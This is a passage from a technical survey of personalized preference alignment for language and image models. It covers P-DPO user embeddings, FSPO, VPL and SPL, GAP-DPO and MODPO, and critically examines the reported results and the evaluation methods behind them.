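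In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users give one response a reward 0.5 higher than the alternative, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it a reward 10.5 lower. Pooled DPO picks the offensive response. Maximizing average reward rejects it, and so does minimizing the largest regret. These two criteria disagree when the minority is below about 4.5% of the population. The average then favors the offensive response, because the majority's small gains outweigh the minority's losses. Minimizing the largest regret still rejects it, because the minority's regret would be 10.5 regardless of the group's size.

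Defenders of the worst-case criterion can reply that the argument about arbitrary constants rules out maximizing the minimum reward but not minimizing the maximum regret. Regret is the difference between two rewards for the same user type, so any constant cancels. The theorem doesn't apply to regret because regret also depends on how much a type likes other responses. In practice, a worst-case rule can also be used without knowing how common each type is. This helps when the annotators include too few people from some group, because an average over annotators would give that group less weight than its share of users.

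The strongest objection to using regret is that adding a response nobody would choose can change which response wins. Suppose type A gives X and Y rewards of 3 and 2, and type B gives them 0 and 2. The largest regret is 2 for X and 1 for Y, so Y wins. Now add a response Z, which type A gives 6 and type B gives −10. Nobody would choose Z as a compromise, but it raises type A's regret to 3 for X and 4 for Y, so X wins. Average reward favors Y with or without Z. Regret is also sensitive to errors in the learned policies. If a rare type's policy overfits a handful of annotators, its implicit rewards can become too large, and the shared policy will then shift toward a preference that nobody holds so strongly.

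Both criteria assume that a unit of reward means the same thing for everyone. In the Bradley–Terry model, that unit measures how consistently people choose, so someone who cares deeply but answers carelessly appears to have little at stake. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, Gölz and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback. This method relies on votes alone, looking for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

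Ramesh and colleagues also define a loss that mixes the average and worst-group losses in proportions the developer sets. On their synthetic data, putting more weight on the worst-group loss steadily improved the worst group's result and worsened the average. Shirali and colleagues accept that policymakers might give disadvantaged people more weight, and regard the choice of criterion as a social and policy question rather than a purely technical one.

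## Learning an embedding for each user

When a system can identify the user and has some of their past comparisons, it can adapt to that user's preferences instead of applying one compromise policy to everyone. Li and colleagues introduced personalized DPO (P-DPO), which trains a single policy conditioned on a user embedding and learns an embedding for each annotator at the same time. This does not require sorting annotators into types, and each new annotator adds an entry to the embedding table rather than another copy of the model.

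### How an identifier becomes part of the prompt

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of d numbers. For the models of 6 to 8 billion parameters in these experiments, d is 4,096. P-DPO looks up the user's identifier in a table, retrieves T vectors of the same length and places them before the prompt's vectors. The model processes these added vectors like the start of the prompt, although they don't correspond to real words. Training adjusts them until they steer the output toward what the user chose. Researchers call this technique soft prompting. Most of the experiments used T = 10, which gives each user 40,960 numbers.

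Sometimes developers also have text about the user, such as their age, occupation or a statement of what they want from a chatbot. P-DPO inserts the ordinary token vectors of this text after the learned ones, which can capture tastes that appear only in the user's choices. A new user has no entry in the table, so P-DPO uses a generic embedding, plus any text the user supplies.

### Personal offsets and shared vectors

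Li and colleagues propose two ways to build the table. The individualized model gives user i the embedding

e_i = e_0 + o_i,

where e_0 is the generic embedding and o_i is a personal offset. All annotators help to train e_0, so each offset only has to encode how one person departs from the common taste.

The cluster-based model instead builds every embedding from the same K sets of vectors:

e_i = w_i1 V_1 + … + w_iK V_K.

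Each V_k is the same size as a full user embedding, and user i has K weights, w_ik. If every user had one weight of 1 and the rest 0, users would fall into K separate clusters. The weights can take other values, so a user can also be a blend of clusters.

The cluster-based model is a low-rank approximation of the individualized table. With 1,500 users and the generic entry, the full table is a matrix of 1,501 rows and 40,960 columns, or about 61 million numbers. The model replaces it with the product of a 1,501 × K matrix of weights and a K × 40,960 matrix of shared vectors. The product has rank at most K, so every row is a combination of the same K vectors. With K = 10, the two smaller matrices hold about 425,000 numbers, less than 1% of the full table. Each user then has only ten numbers of their own, which helps when a dataset contains few comparisons per person. But the model cannot represent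 an embedding that is not a combination of the shared vectors.

The shared vectors are not latent types like those in EM-DPO. No amount of data could identify the individual V_k, because multiplying them by any invertible K × K matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every user's embedding unchanged. The weights also differ from responsibilities, which give the probability that an annotator belongs to each type. A P-DPO user with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 doesn't belong to one of two types with equal probability, but has an embedding halfway between two shared vectors, and may get medium-length summaries if those vectors produce long and short ones.

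### The loss and its generic term

Let m(u) be the usual DPO reward margin, with the conditional policy π(y|x, u) in place of π(y|x). The reference policy does not receive u. P-DPO minimizes

−E[ α log σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) log σ(m(u_0)) ],

where u is the user who made the comparison and u_0 has the same text, if any, but the generic identifier. Each comparison therefore trains the policy twice, once as the user's own choice and once as the choice of an unknown person. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

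The generic term prepares the policy for new users. Without it (α = 1), training would never use the generic embedding on its own. In the cluster-based model, the generic user's weights would receive no gradient and keep their starting values. In the individualized model, e_0 would change, but only as part of the sums e_0 + o_i, so it would not be trained to work alone. When Li and colleagues set α to 1 in their first experiment, accuracy on the training annotators rose from 91.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy on new annotators fluctuated wildly during training.

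Since the generic term is pooled DPO, new users get the pooled preference, whatever their own tastes.

### Length preferences and empty summaries

Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They kept the ten workers who had made the most comparisons but replaced their choices with simulated ones, in which seven workers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The policy received only an identifier for each worker. The table shows how often the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly.

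| Method | Workers who prefer longer | Workers who prefer shorter | New workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, individualized | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, K = 5 | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| P-DPO, K = 2 | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

The two figures for pooled DPO add up to almost 100% because the groups have opposite preferences, so a policy that ignores the user is right about one group whenever it is wrong about the other. P-DPO avoids this limit for workers it has seen, but does no better than pooled DPO for new workers. It could not have done much better for them, since always ranking the longer summary first would score only 64% on their comparisons.

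The poor score for K = 2 is surprising, because two shared vectors are enough to represent two tastes. The cause must therefore be training rather than a lack of capacity. The standard error across the three minority workers was 9 points, so accuracy was far higher for some of them than for others. When Li and colleagues learned one vector per user instead of ten, overall accuracy on the training workers fell only from 91.0% to 88.8%. With 40 workers, accuracy stayed above 90% for both groups, although the 30 additional workers had supplied about 490 comparisons each, compared with 2,300 for each of the original ten. However, these results are for a taste for length, which is very simple to learn.

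On 50 test posts, the trained policy wrote long summaries for the majority workers but always ended the text immediately for the three minority workers, producing empty summaries.

Li and colleagues consider this result correct, and the formulas support their view. A simulated minority worker always picks the shorter summary, so the Bradley–Terry model requires σ(reward difference) = 1, which is true only if the difference is infinite. An infinite difference outweighs any penalty for leaving the reference policy, so all the probability moves to the shortest possible response, which has length zero. By the same reasoning, the ideal summary for a majority worker would be infinitely long.

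A real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary. The data contained no evidence of this because no worker compared an empty summary with a real one, and the loss does not limit how far a policy can extend a tendency beyond the responses it was trained on. Real annotators are less consistent than simulated ones, which keeps the ideal margin finite, but a short record can look perfectly consistent by chance. Someone who prefers the shorter summary 80% of the time has a 33% chance of choosing it in all of five comparisons. Developers could reduce the risk of the policy shortening summaries too far by including empty or uselessly short ones among the rejected responses.

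### Six simulated profiles

The next experiment used a dataset in which GPT-4 had compared responses while following one of six instructions, which formed three opposite pairs covering expertise, amount of detail and friendliness. Li and colleagues treated each instruction as one user with 8,000 to 9,400 comparisons and trained the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu without giving it the instructions. GPT-4 then judged responses to 50 new prompts. The table shows how often it preferred P-DPO's responses.

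| Profile | Against pooled DPO | Against prompting with the true preference |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary-school level | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| PhD level | 86.7% | 74.4% |
| Concise | 100% | 90.5% |
| Detailed | 63.0% | 48.0% |
| Friendly | 100% | 59.1% |
| Unfriendly | 100% | 76.0% |
| Mean | 90.9% | 70.2% |

Pooled DPO is a weak baseline here because every profile has an exact opposite with about as much data, and their preferences largely cancel. P-DPO beat the original Tulu model 88.9% of the time, almost as often as it beat pooled DPO.

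The comparison with prompting is more informative. P-DPO usually beat a Tulu model that was given the user's preference in its prompt, a baseline Li and colleagues call an oracle. But the prompted model had no preference training, while P-DPO was trained on about 48,000 comparisons. Running DPO with the preference written in the prompt would show whether the learned vectors work better than a written description. With 50 prompts per profile, each win rate also has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

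### Real users, with GPT-4o as the judge

The third experiment used PRISM, a dataset in which annotators from 75 countries rated chatbot responses and described themselves and their preferences. Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on these data. Their pooled DPO baseline also received the text about each user, so the comparison tests the effect of adding the identifiers. GPT-4o simulated each user, given the person's profile, feedback and other ratings.

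On 76 samples from 20 users, P-DPO's win rate against pooled DPO was 64.5% with individual offsets, 61.8% with K = 10 and 65.8% with K = 100. These are 49, 47 and 50 wins, which are too close to rank the three versions. Each win rate has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 51% to 73% for the lowest and 55% to 76% for the highest. The true uncertainty is larger because several samples came from the same user.

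Li and colleagues also counted a tie as a win for both sides, so 50% is the wrong benchmark. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each score 60%. Half of the 20 users did not appear in the training data. P-DPO used the generic embedding for them, so any advantage over pooled DPO could not have come from modeling their individual tastes.

A version of P-DPO without the text about users won 39 of the same 76 samples (51.3%). That is only one win more than half, with ties included, though Li and colleagues describe it as outperforming pooled DPO. On a larger sample of 256 conversation turns from 70 users, the same version won 65.4%, with a standard error of about 3 points. The larger sample is stronger evidence that identifiers help, although the result depends on the same tie rule and simulated judge.

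### A blind test with the original participants

In 2025, two years after the PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to test models trained on their own ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of them four unlabeled models based on Llama 3.1: the original model, one trained with pooled DPO, one trained with P-DPO, and one whose prompt contained information about the participant. P-DPO used shared vectors and ten learned tokens per user, but no text about the person.

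Participants first wrote a prompt and chose the best of the four responses. They chose P-DPO 31.8% of the time, pooled DPO 28.5%, the original model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. P-DPO received 53% of the choices that went to either it or pooled DPO. Its lead over pooled DPO was borderline statistically significant, and it was not significant when participants picked their favorite after longer conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated P-DPO 5.8 points above the original model and pooled DPO 4.3 points above it. The 1.5-point difference, which was statistically significant, is the gain from individual embeddings.

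Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a diverse group's preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's prompts reveal something about their tastes, which lets pooled DPO adapt to them without identifiers. They also suspect that most users like many of the same things. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants said their written preferences from 2023 still applied.

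Response length accounts for part of the fine-tuned models' advantage over the original model. First responses averaged about 355 characters for the two fine-tuned models and 306 for the original, and participants tended to choose longer ones. P-DPO's advantage remained significant after adjusting for length, while pooled DPO's shrank more. The prompted models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, wrote the shortest responses, which explains much of their poor results. Larger models may make better use of a description.

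The study also tested GPT-4o as a judge, the method behind the earlier win rates. When GPT-4o played each participant and read the actual conversations, it identified the person's favorite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. GPT-4o recovered the overall gap between fine-tuned and other models but ranked pooled DPO above P-DPO. Li and colleagues gave their judge more information, including the user's other ratings, so it may have been more accurate. Even so, this kind of judge is poorly suited to measuring a small gain from personalization.

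### Other embeddings for language models

LoRe and PAL represent each user with a single learned vector. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train one version of LoRe and two of PAL on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, for simulated users who had each labeled four or eight pairs. GPT-4o compared their responses with the original model's. The three versions won 68% to 79% of comparisons on media reviews, but only 51% to 52% on scientific explanations for readers of different educational levels, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

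On role-playing dialogue, all three versions ranked about 67% of held-out pairs correctly, but LoRe won 65% of comparisons on the text it wrote, while the two PAL versions won only 28% and 33%. A policy can learn which of two existing responses a user prefers and still write worse responses itself. The high accuracies in the Reddit experiment therefore do not show that P-DPO wrote good summaries, and some of its summaries were empty.

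A learned embedding also works only with the model it was trained with. Developers who switch to another model have to learn the embeddings again, but they can reuse a written description of the user.

P-DPO's table of user embeddings is fixed once training ends. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) updates each user's embedding after every round of interaction. It uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO, and trains the embedding to predict the user's written feedback. When the user gives none, the model estimates the missing score itself. In a test with 256 user profiles, where feedback arrived after 25% to 75% of interactions, the method scored 4.6 to 4.7 out of 10, compared with 2.4 for the original model. A model trained with written profiles instead of embeddings scored 4.5 to 4.7. As in the test with PRISM participants, training accounted for most of the improvement, and the learned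 embeddings added 0.05 to 0.22 points.

### Image models

User embeddings are also used in image generation, where tastes in color, lighting and composition are hard to put into words. Diffusion models create an image by removing noise step by step, and nobody can compute the exact probability of the finished image. Diffusion-DPO therefore replaces log-probabilities with denoising errors. It trains the model to reduce its denoising error, relative to the reference model's, more on the preferred image than on the rejected one.

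Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, add a user embedding to this loss. Their method, PPD, gives four of the user's past choices to a vision-language model and uses the model's internal state as the embedding. PPD does this instead of learning a table of embeddings because a new user would have no entry in the table. New attention layers feed the embedding into the image model, Stable Cascade, whose other weights stay fixed. During training, PPD sometimes replaces the embedding with zeros, which prepares the model for unknown users much as the generic term does in P-DPO.

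One test of PPD's single conditional model used three simulated users. Each user's choices followed a different automatic score, for match with the prompt, visual appeal or predicted human preference. On average, PPD scored higher on all three than a Diffusion-DPO model trained on the original human choices without user information. But its gains over that model were only about 40% to 60% of those achieved by three separately trained models.

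For real users, GPT-4o preferred PPD's images to those of the original Stable Cascade 81% of the time. The rate was 83% for users in the training data and 78% for new ones, a difference that could be chance. The abstract gives an average of 76%. GPT-4o did not compare PPD with ordinary Diffusion-DPO for these users, so the figures combine the benefit of personalization with that of preference training in general. In the simulated test, PPD beat the original model on predicted human preference 93% of the time but beat Diffusion-DPO only 80% of the time, which suggests that a substantial part of the benefit comes from general preference training.

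Another way to handle sparse data is to let similar users learn from one another. Dunlop, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization*, connect users to the visual attributes they like or dislike and compute each embedding from this network. A language model receives the embedding as a soft prompt and writes instructions for an image editor. For a comparison by user u, the loss is

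L(u) + λ · Σ w_uv L(v) / Σ w_uv,

where L(v) is the DPO loss on the same comparison with the embedding of a neighbor v, w_uv measures how similar the two users are, and λ is 0.15. P-DPO's generic term treats every choice as partly an unknown person's, while this loss treats it as partly a similar person's. As Dunlop and colleagues define it, however, similarity depends on how many attributes two users are both connected to. Two people with strong and opposite opinions about the same attributes would count as close neighbors.

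*PIPE* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also uses shared components. It models a user's reward as a weighted sum of the rewards of K base types. It estimates the weights from the user's choices by logistic regression, then uses them as the user's embedding when fine-tuning an image model with Diffusion-DPO. Each weight measures how much one base type's reward counts, whereas the weights in P-DPO's cluster-based model have no direct meaning because they blend inputs to the language model.

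PIPE won 63.2% of comparisons with PPD and 66.2% of comparisons with SDXL, an image model without this training. If these rates followed a Bradley–Terry model, PPD would beat SDXL only 53% of the time, far below its 81% win rate against Stable Cascade. The two evaluations may differ in their base models and judges, and the gap is a reason not to compare win rates across papers.

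## Conditioning on a user's profile or past choices

P-DPO learns its user embeddings during training, so a new user gets only the generic one. Other methods compute the conditioning input from information the user supplies, usually a few comparisons or a written description. The model learns from many users how to use this information, so it needs no further training for a new user. These methods are worth using only if they outperform putting the same information in the prompt of an untuned model, which takes much less compute.

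### Past comparisons in the prompt

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, use the text of the user's past comparisons as the condition. Their method, few-shot preference optimization, treats each user as a small learning problem of its own, an approach known as meta-learning. Each training step has three parts:

1. Pick a user and draw a few of their comparisons as examples.
2. Put the examples in the prompt, with both responses and the user's choice, and add a new request.
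3. Apply the DPO or IPO loss to the user's choice between two responses to the new request.

Two users can label the same pair of responses in opposite ways, and the examples of their past choices are then the only input that differs. A policy that ignores these examples can do no better than a policy trained on pooled data. The examples also change each time a user appears, so the policy has to learn from whichever choices it receives.

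Suppose a user's reward for a sentence about cats exceeds the reward for one about dogs by 2z, where z varies across users and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One user judges three such pairs and picks the cat sentence every time. FSPO puts the three judged pairs in the prompt, followed by a request to talk about a pet. Without these examples, the best estimate is a 50% chance that this user picks a cat sentence over a dog sentence. By Bayes' rule, the first choice raises this to 70% and all three raise it to 83%. A perfectly trained FSPO policy would have implicit rewards that match these probabilities, even though Bayes' rule is not programmed into it. If the three pairs had instead compared birds with rabbits, and everyone preferred birds, the estimate would have stayed at 50%.

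A user's choices on a fixed set of eight pairs can produce only 2⁸ = 256 different records, so they can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user.

### Simulated users

Few datasets contain many choices from each of many people, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million comparisons. Their largest test, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas, each built up from an age, a gender and a region. These personas are simulated, although the paper's results section describes them as real users. GPT-4o judged responses on each persona's behalf.

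The first personas were too vague to predict a user's choices reliably. Given the same persona and the same pair of responses, GPT-4o's choices had an average entropy of 0.64 nats, which corresponds to picking the same response about two times in three. Singh and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o add details to a persona whenever the description did not determine its choice. The entropy fell to 0.13 nats, which corresponds to the same response about 97 times in 100. They also discarded pairs for which the choice depended on the order of the responses. These steps produce clean training data, but the simulated users are far more consistent than people usually are, so eight choices from a real person would reveal less than eight from a simulated one.

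### Comparison with prompting alone

The table shows how often GPT-4o, given the persona, preferred each method's Roleplay responses to those of the untuned 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The untuned model had no information about the user except where noted in the table.

| Method | Information about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | Past choices | 63.2% |
| Pooled IPO | None | 72.4% |
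| FSPO with the DPO loss | Past choices | 81.3% |
| FSPO with the IPO loss | Past choices | 82.6% |
| FSPO with an inferred description | Past choices | 90.3% |
| Untuned model | The true persona | 90.9% |

FSPO clearly beat an untuned model that received the same kind of examples. Pooled IPO, which used no information about the user, achieved more than half of that advantage, winning 72.4% of comparisons. The gain from using the examples is therefore closer to 10 points than to 32.

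With four examples, FSPO only matched pooled IPO. Its win rate was 65.7% with one example, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. The increase from four to eight suggests that more examples might help further, but Singh and colleagues did not test more than eight.

Simpler preferences require fewer examples. In a test on media reviews, where users differed only in the sentiment and length they preferred, FSPO won 78.4% of comparisons with four examples and 80.4% with eight. For users whose combination of preferences was absent from training, such as short and negative reviews, FSPO improved from 71.3% with four examples to 73.6% with eight, while the untuned model fell slightly from 61.9% to 59.1%. A larger model might make better use of examples in its prompt, and Singh and colleagues leave open how far stronger base models would change the results.

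### Written descriptions

In the last row of the table, an untuned model given the true persona did better than FSPO with eight choices, which shows that a good description can make preference training unnecessary. The comparison somewhat favors the description, because the judge read the same persona and may have rewarded answers that echoed it. Real users also rarely write a paragraph about their tastes before asking a question.

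Singh and colleagues therefore trained FSPO to write the user description. The policy first writes a description based on the example choices, then answers with both the choices and the description in its prompt. To train the first step, they generated several descriptions of each simulated user and preferred those closer to the user's true persona. This requires true personas, which exist for simulated users but not for most real ones. At deployment, the system can write the description once and reuse it.

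This step raised the win rate from 82.6% to 90.3%. Singh and colleagues call the untuned model given the true persona an upper bound, but a tuned model given the true persona could presumably do better.

The inferred personas can match users only loosely. One simulated user was a 53-year-old travel blogger who valued long-term financial security and enjoyed dark humor. The policy generated a persona of someone who puts nature and human connection above material wealth, and it suggested volunteering in a community garden. Singh and colleagues consider this a qualitative match, though it misses the travel writing and contradicts the interest in financial security. A user could still read and correct such a description, unlike a list of 1,024 numbers. Personas that start from age, gender and region also risk stereotyping users.

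### A test with 50 people

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 participants online. Each judged nine pairs, which served as the examples, and then chose between two answers to each of 11 new questions. The questions resembled requests for recommendations, and the researchers matched the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints. Participants chose FSPO's answer over the untuned model's 68% of the time, and over that of a model fine-tuned on the dataset's varied answers 72% of the time.

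Neither baseline had pooled preference training or the participant's choices in its prompt. In the simulation, pooled IPO beat the untuned model 72% of the time, so general preference training could explain the entire 68%. This is a serious possibility because most of the benefit in the earlier test with returning PRISM participants came from pooled DPO.

Other evidence suggests that real people's past choices help predict their preferences. On PRISM, FSPO's implicit reward ranked 82.8% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 61.7% for pooled IPO. This test did not measure the quality of newly generated responses.

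### Compressing choices into a vector

Eight comparisons with full responses take up a lot of space in a prompt. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, compress them into a short vector instead. Their method, VPL, has two parts. An encoder takes the user's comparisons C and outputs a bell curve over possible vectors z, with a mean and a variance for each number in the vector. A reward model then scores a response given z. Training maximizes

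E[log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z))] − λ · KL(q(z|C) ‖ p(z)),

where the encoder's distribution q(z|C) supplies z, p(z) is a standard bell curve and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards vectors that help to predict the user's choices. The second keeps the encoder from claiming more certainty than the evidence supports.

One number, z, is enough to describe the cat lover. Before any choices, z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ideal encoder would move the mean to 0.61 after one cat choice and to 1.03 after three, while the standard deviation would shrink to 0.80 and then 0.66. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty gives the same predictions as before, 70% and 83%. Ideally, FSPO and VPL would make the same predictions, but VPL summarizes the choices in two numbers, the mean and standard deviation, while FSPO keeps the text of six sentences in its prompt.

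The uncertainty about z also helps to decide what to ask. Poddar and colleagues select the questions whose answers should reveal the most about z, so they would ask this user to compare cats with dogs rather than birds with rabbits. In simulated control tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

The language experiments with VPL used responses that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty and other qualities. Each simulated user cared about one quality, and the researchers removed response pairs on which all users agreed. With two types of user and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, VPL predicted 76.4% of choices correctly, compared with 47.2% for a pooled reward model. With four types and the much smaller GPT-2, VPL predicted 61.5% correctly and the pooled model 53.5%. Users supplied between two and eight comparisons, and VPL still beat the pooled model when a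 quarter of these comparisons were wrong.

The comparisons came from a fixed pool, which held only 16 pairs in the Llama experiment, so at deployment users would in effect answer a standard questionnaire. It is less clear whether the encoder could interpret the choices users make in ordinary conversation, which Poddar and colleagues name as future work.

### When the vector goes unused

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often learns to ignore z. The encoder then gives every user the same bell curve, and the method reduces to a single pooled reward model. This is posterior collapse, a familiar problem in other models with the same kind of objective.

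The penalty can make collapse the best solution. In the cat example, moving the bell curve after three choices produces a KL divergence of 0.65 but improves the expected log-likelihood of the next choice by at most 0.24. If λ is 1 and each vector predicts only one choice, ignoring the user is always at least as good, because a vector cannot provide more information about the next choice than it contains.

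But Kim and Kim used values of λ between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, which make the penalty negligible, so it doesn't explain their results on its own. They suggest that the vector is mostly noise early in training, and that the reward model can already predict many choices from the text of the responses. The reward model therefore stops using z. The encoder then gets no signal about which vectors help, and only the penalty, however small, still acts on it.

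They measured collapse by the share of numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between users. With four types of user, this share was zero for VPL at every λ they tried, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a pooled reward model. With two types, the 3-billion-parameter version collapsed at the smallest λ but not at one ten times larger. At the larger λ, 88% of the numbers varied noticeably between users, but accuracy was 62.4% against 62.3% for the pooled model, so z can vary between users without giving the reward model useful information.

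These results are hard to reconcile with the 76.4% that Poddar and colleagues reported. They set λ to zero for this dataset, a value Kim and Kim did not test. The test pairs also seem to differ, since a pooled model could not reach 62% if two equally common types disagreed on every pair.

### Reversing a user's choices

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), creates an opposite user for every user by reversing all of that user's choices. In the cat example, the opposite user picked the dog sentence three times. An ideal encoder would give this user a mean of −1.03 and the same standard deviation of 0.66, since the reversed choices show the opposite preference but are equally consistent. A collapsed encoder gives both users the same output. SPL adds a loss that penalizes the two users' means for pointing in the same direction and their variances for differing.

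SPL also changes the model in two ways. First, it adds a flow, a series of invertible steps that can bend the bell curve into a shape with several peaks. Each step multiplies z by a scale and adds a shift. The encoder produces an extra vector for the user and another for the opposite user. SPL computes the shift from half their difference and the scale from half their sum, which keeps information that changes sign when the choices are reversed separate from information that does not. Second, SPL lets z rescale the features of each response, so that z can have a large effect when it is informative and a small effect when it is uncertain.

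With four types of user, Kim and Kim raised accuracy over the pooled model from 57.1% to 61.6% using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 57.4% to 62.2% using an 8-billion-parameter one. With two types, the gain was about one percentage point. SPL took less than 2% more computing time than VPL and never collapsed.

The flow matters most. On the larger model, using the swap loss without the flow left z completely inactive, while combining the flow with either of the other parts gave about 62.1% accuracy. On the smaller model, though, removing the swap loss cut accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

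SPL needs about as many examples as FSPO. These results are based on up to eight comparisons per user. With two to four comparisons, the advantage over the pooled model shrank to 1.2 points.

### From a reward model to a DPO policy

Kim and Kim tested only reward models. Poddar and colleagues did train policies conditioned on z, but by reinforcement learning and only in simulations where an agent moves through a maze or a robot puts objects where the user wants them. To condition a language policy, developers could supply z as an extra input, much as P-DPO supplies a user embedding, and minimize

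−E[log σ(m(z))] + λ · KL(q(z|C) ‖ p(z)),

where m(z) is the reward margin of the conditional policy π(y|x, z). Kim and Kim propose this kind of extension to DPO in an appendix. For a new user, the system would run the encoder once on the questionnaire answers and store the result.

The only direct evidence about generated text is discouraging. In Singh and colleagues' Roleplay test, VPL won 67.3% of comparisons with the untuned model, which is 4 points more than putting the choices in the untuned model's prompt but 5 points less than pooled IPO. The closest success is in image generation, where PPD conditions a diffusion policy on a vector computed from four past choices. Nobody has shown that SPL's higher accuracy as a reward model leads to better writing.

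### Choosing training pairs from a user's own texts

Many people leave behind reviews, headlines or abstracts but never compare two responses, so developers have to construct the preference pairs themselves. One obvious way is to treat the user's own text as preferred and a sample from the model as rejected. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this on four writing tasks in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, and DPO did worse on most measures than fine-tuning the model on users' texts.

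Their alternative, GAP-DPO, samples ten candidate responses for each request and gives each one a utility q, which is its word overlap with what the user actually wrote. It then asks which pair would raise the policy's expected utility most after one small DPO step. The step is larger when the policy currently ranks the two responses wrongly. If the gradients for the two responses are roughly perpendicular and equally long, and the policy has not moved far from the one that wrote the candidates, the gain is proportional to

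σ(−m) · (q⁺ − q⁻),

where m is the current reward margin and q⁺ and q⁻ are the utilities of the preferred and rejected responses.

Suppose candidates A, B and C have utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 and implicit rewards of 2, 3 and 0.

| Preferred, rejected | Utility gap | Margin m | σ(−m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.073 |
| A, C | 0.3 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| B, C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.009 |

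GAP-DPO trains on A and B, the pair with the smallest utility gap, because the policy already correctly ranks C last but puts A and B in the wrong order.

In the default version, however, selection happens only once, before DPO starts. The policy and the reference policy are identical at that point, so every DPO margin m is zero and σ(−m) is one half for all pairs. This factor can change the selection only if the margin comes from another model or leaves out the reference policy, as one definition in the appendix does. In the experiments, the factor made little difference outside news headlines. On abstracts, overlap with the user's text (measured by ROUGE-1, which counts shared words) was 0.448 with or without the factor, compared with 0.417 for the best competing method and 0.367 for fine-tuning alone. Most of the benefit came from the simpler rule of pairing the highest-utility candidate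 with the lowest-utility one.

The evaluation favors GAP-DPO because the method selects pairs by word overlap, which the main results also measure. A generated review can share many words with the user's own review because both describe the same product, even if it doesn't sound like the user.

GAP-DPO also needs far more data than the other methods. Jin and colleagues chose the 50 users with the longest histories, and the datasets contain roughly 34 to 71 texts per user. All users share one policy, and at deployment the system retrieves the user's most relevant past texts and adds them to the prompt. The main comparison covers only fine-tuned models, so it does not show how much better GAP-DPO is than an untuned model with the same retrieved texts.

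## Steering one policy between several objectives

Objective weights let someone state directly what a user wants, which the system would otherwise have to infer from embeddings, profiles or past choices. The developer names a few objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and assumes that people differ only in how much they value each one. Latent types, by contrast, need no named objectives. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this kind of steering, in which the output varies with the preferences a user specifies, controllability, and contrasts it with alignment to one preference that stays fixed after training.

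### How other objectives enter the DPO loss

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced multi-objective DPO (MODPO). Each objective i has a reward r_i and a weight w_i, and the policy should maximize the weighted sum of the rewards minus the usual KL penalty. Putting that sum into DPO's formula for the reward gives

Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y) = β log(π_w(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

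Suppose annotators compared responses on objective k alone. Solving for r_k and taking the difference between two responses cancels Z(x), as in ordinary DPO, so the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(y1 beats y2 on objective k) = σ( (m − Σ_{i≠k} w_i Δ_i) / w_k ),

where m is the policy's reward margin between the two responses and Δ_i is their difference in reward on objective i. The MODPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons for objective k. The other objectives appear only as a fixed margin inside σ. Their rewards can come from any source, including a reward model trained on other comparisons or a rule that counts errors.

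For example, let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. Response A's helpfulness reward is 1 higher than B's, so annotators find A more helpful 73% of the time, but its harmlessness reward is 2 lower. The loss is lowest when the margin m satisfies (m + 2(1 − w))/w = 1, which gives m = w − 2(1 − w), the weighted sum of the two reward differences. At w = 0.6, the fitted margin is −0.2, so training favors B even though annotators usually find A more helpful. Before training, m is zero and the formula already gives A a 79% chance of winning, so each comparison that B wins produces a gradient almost four times as large as one that A wins.

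A simpler method, which Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline, minimizes a weighted sum of the ordinary DPO losses for each objective. When every pair has a label for both objectives, this averages choice probabilities instead of rewards, as pooled DPO does with annotators who disagree. The table compares the two methods on this pair. The shares are for β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces only A and B, equally often.

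| Weight on helpfulness | MODPO margin | Share of A | Weighted-loss margin | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
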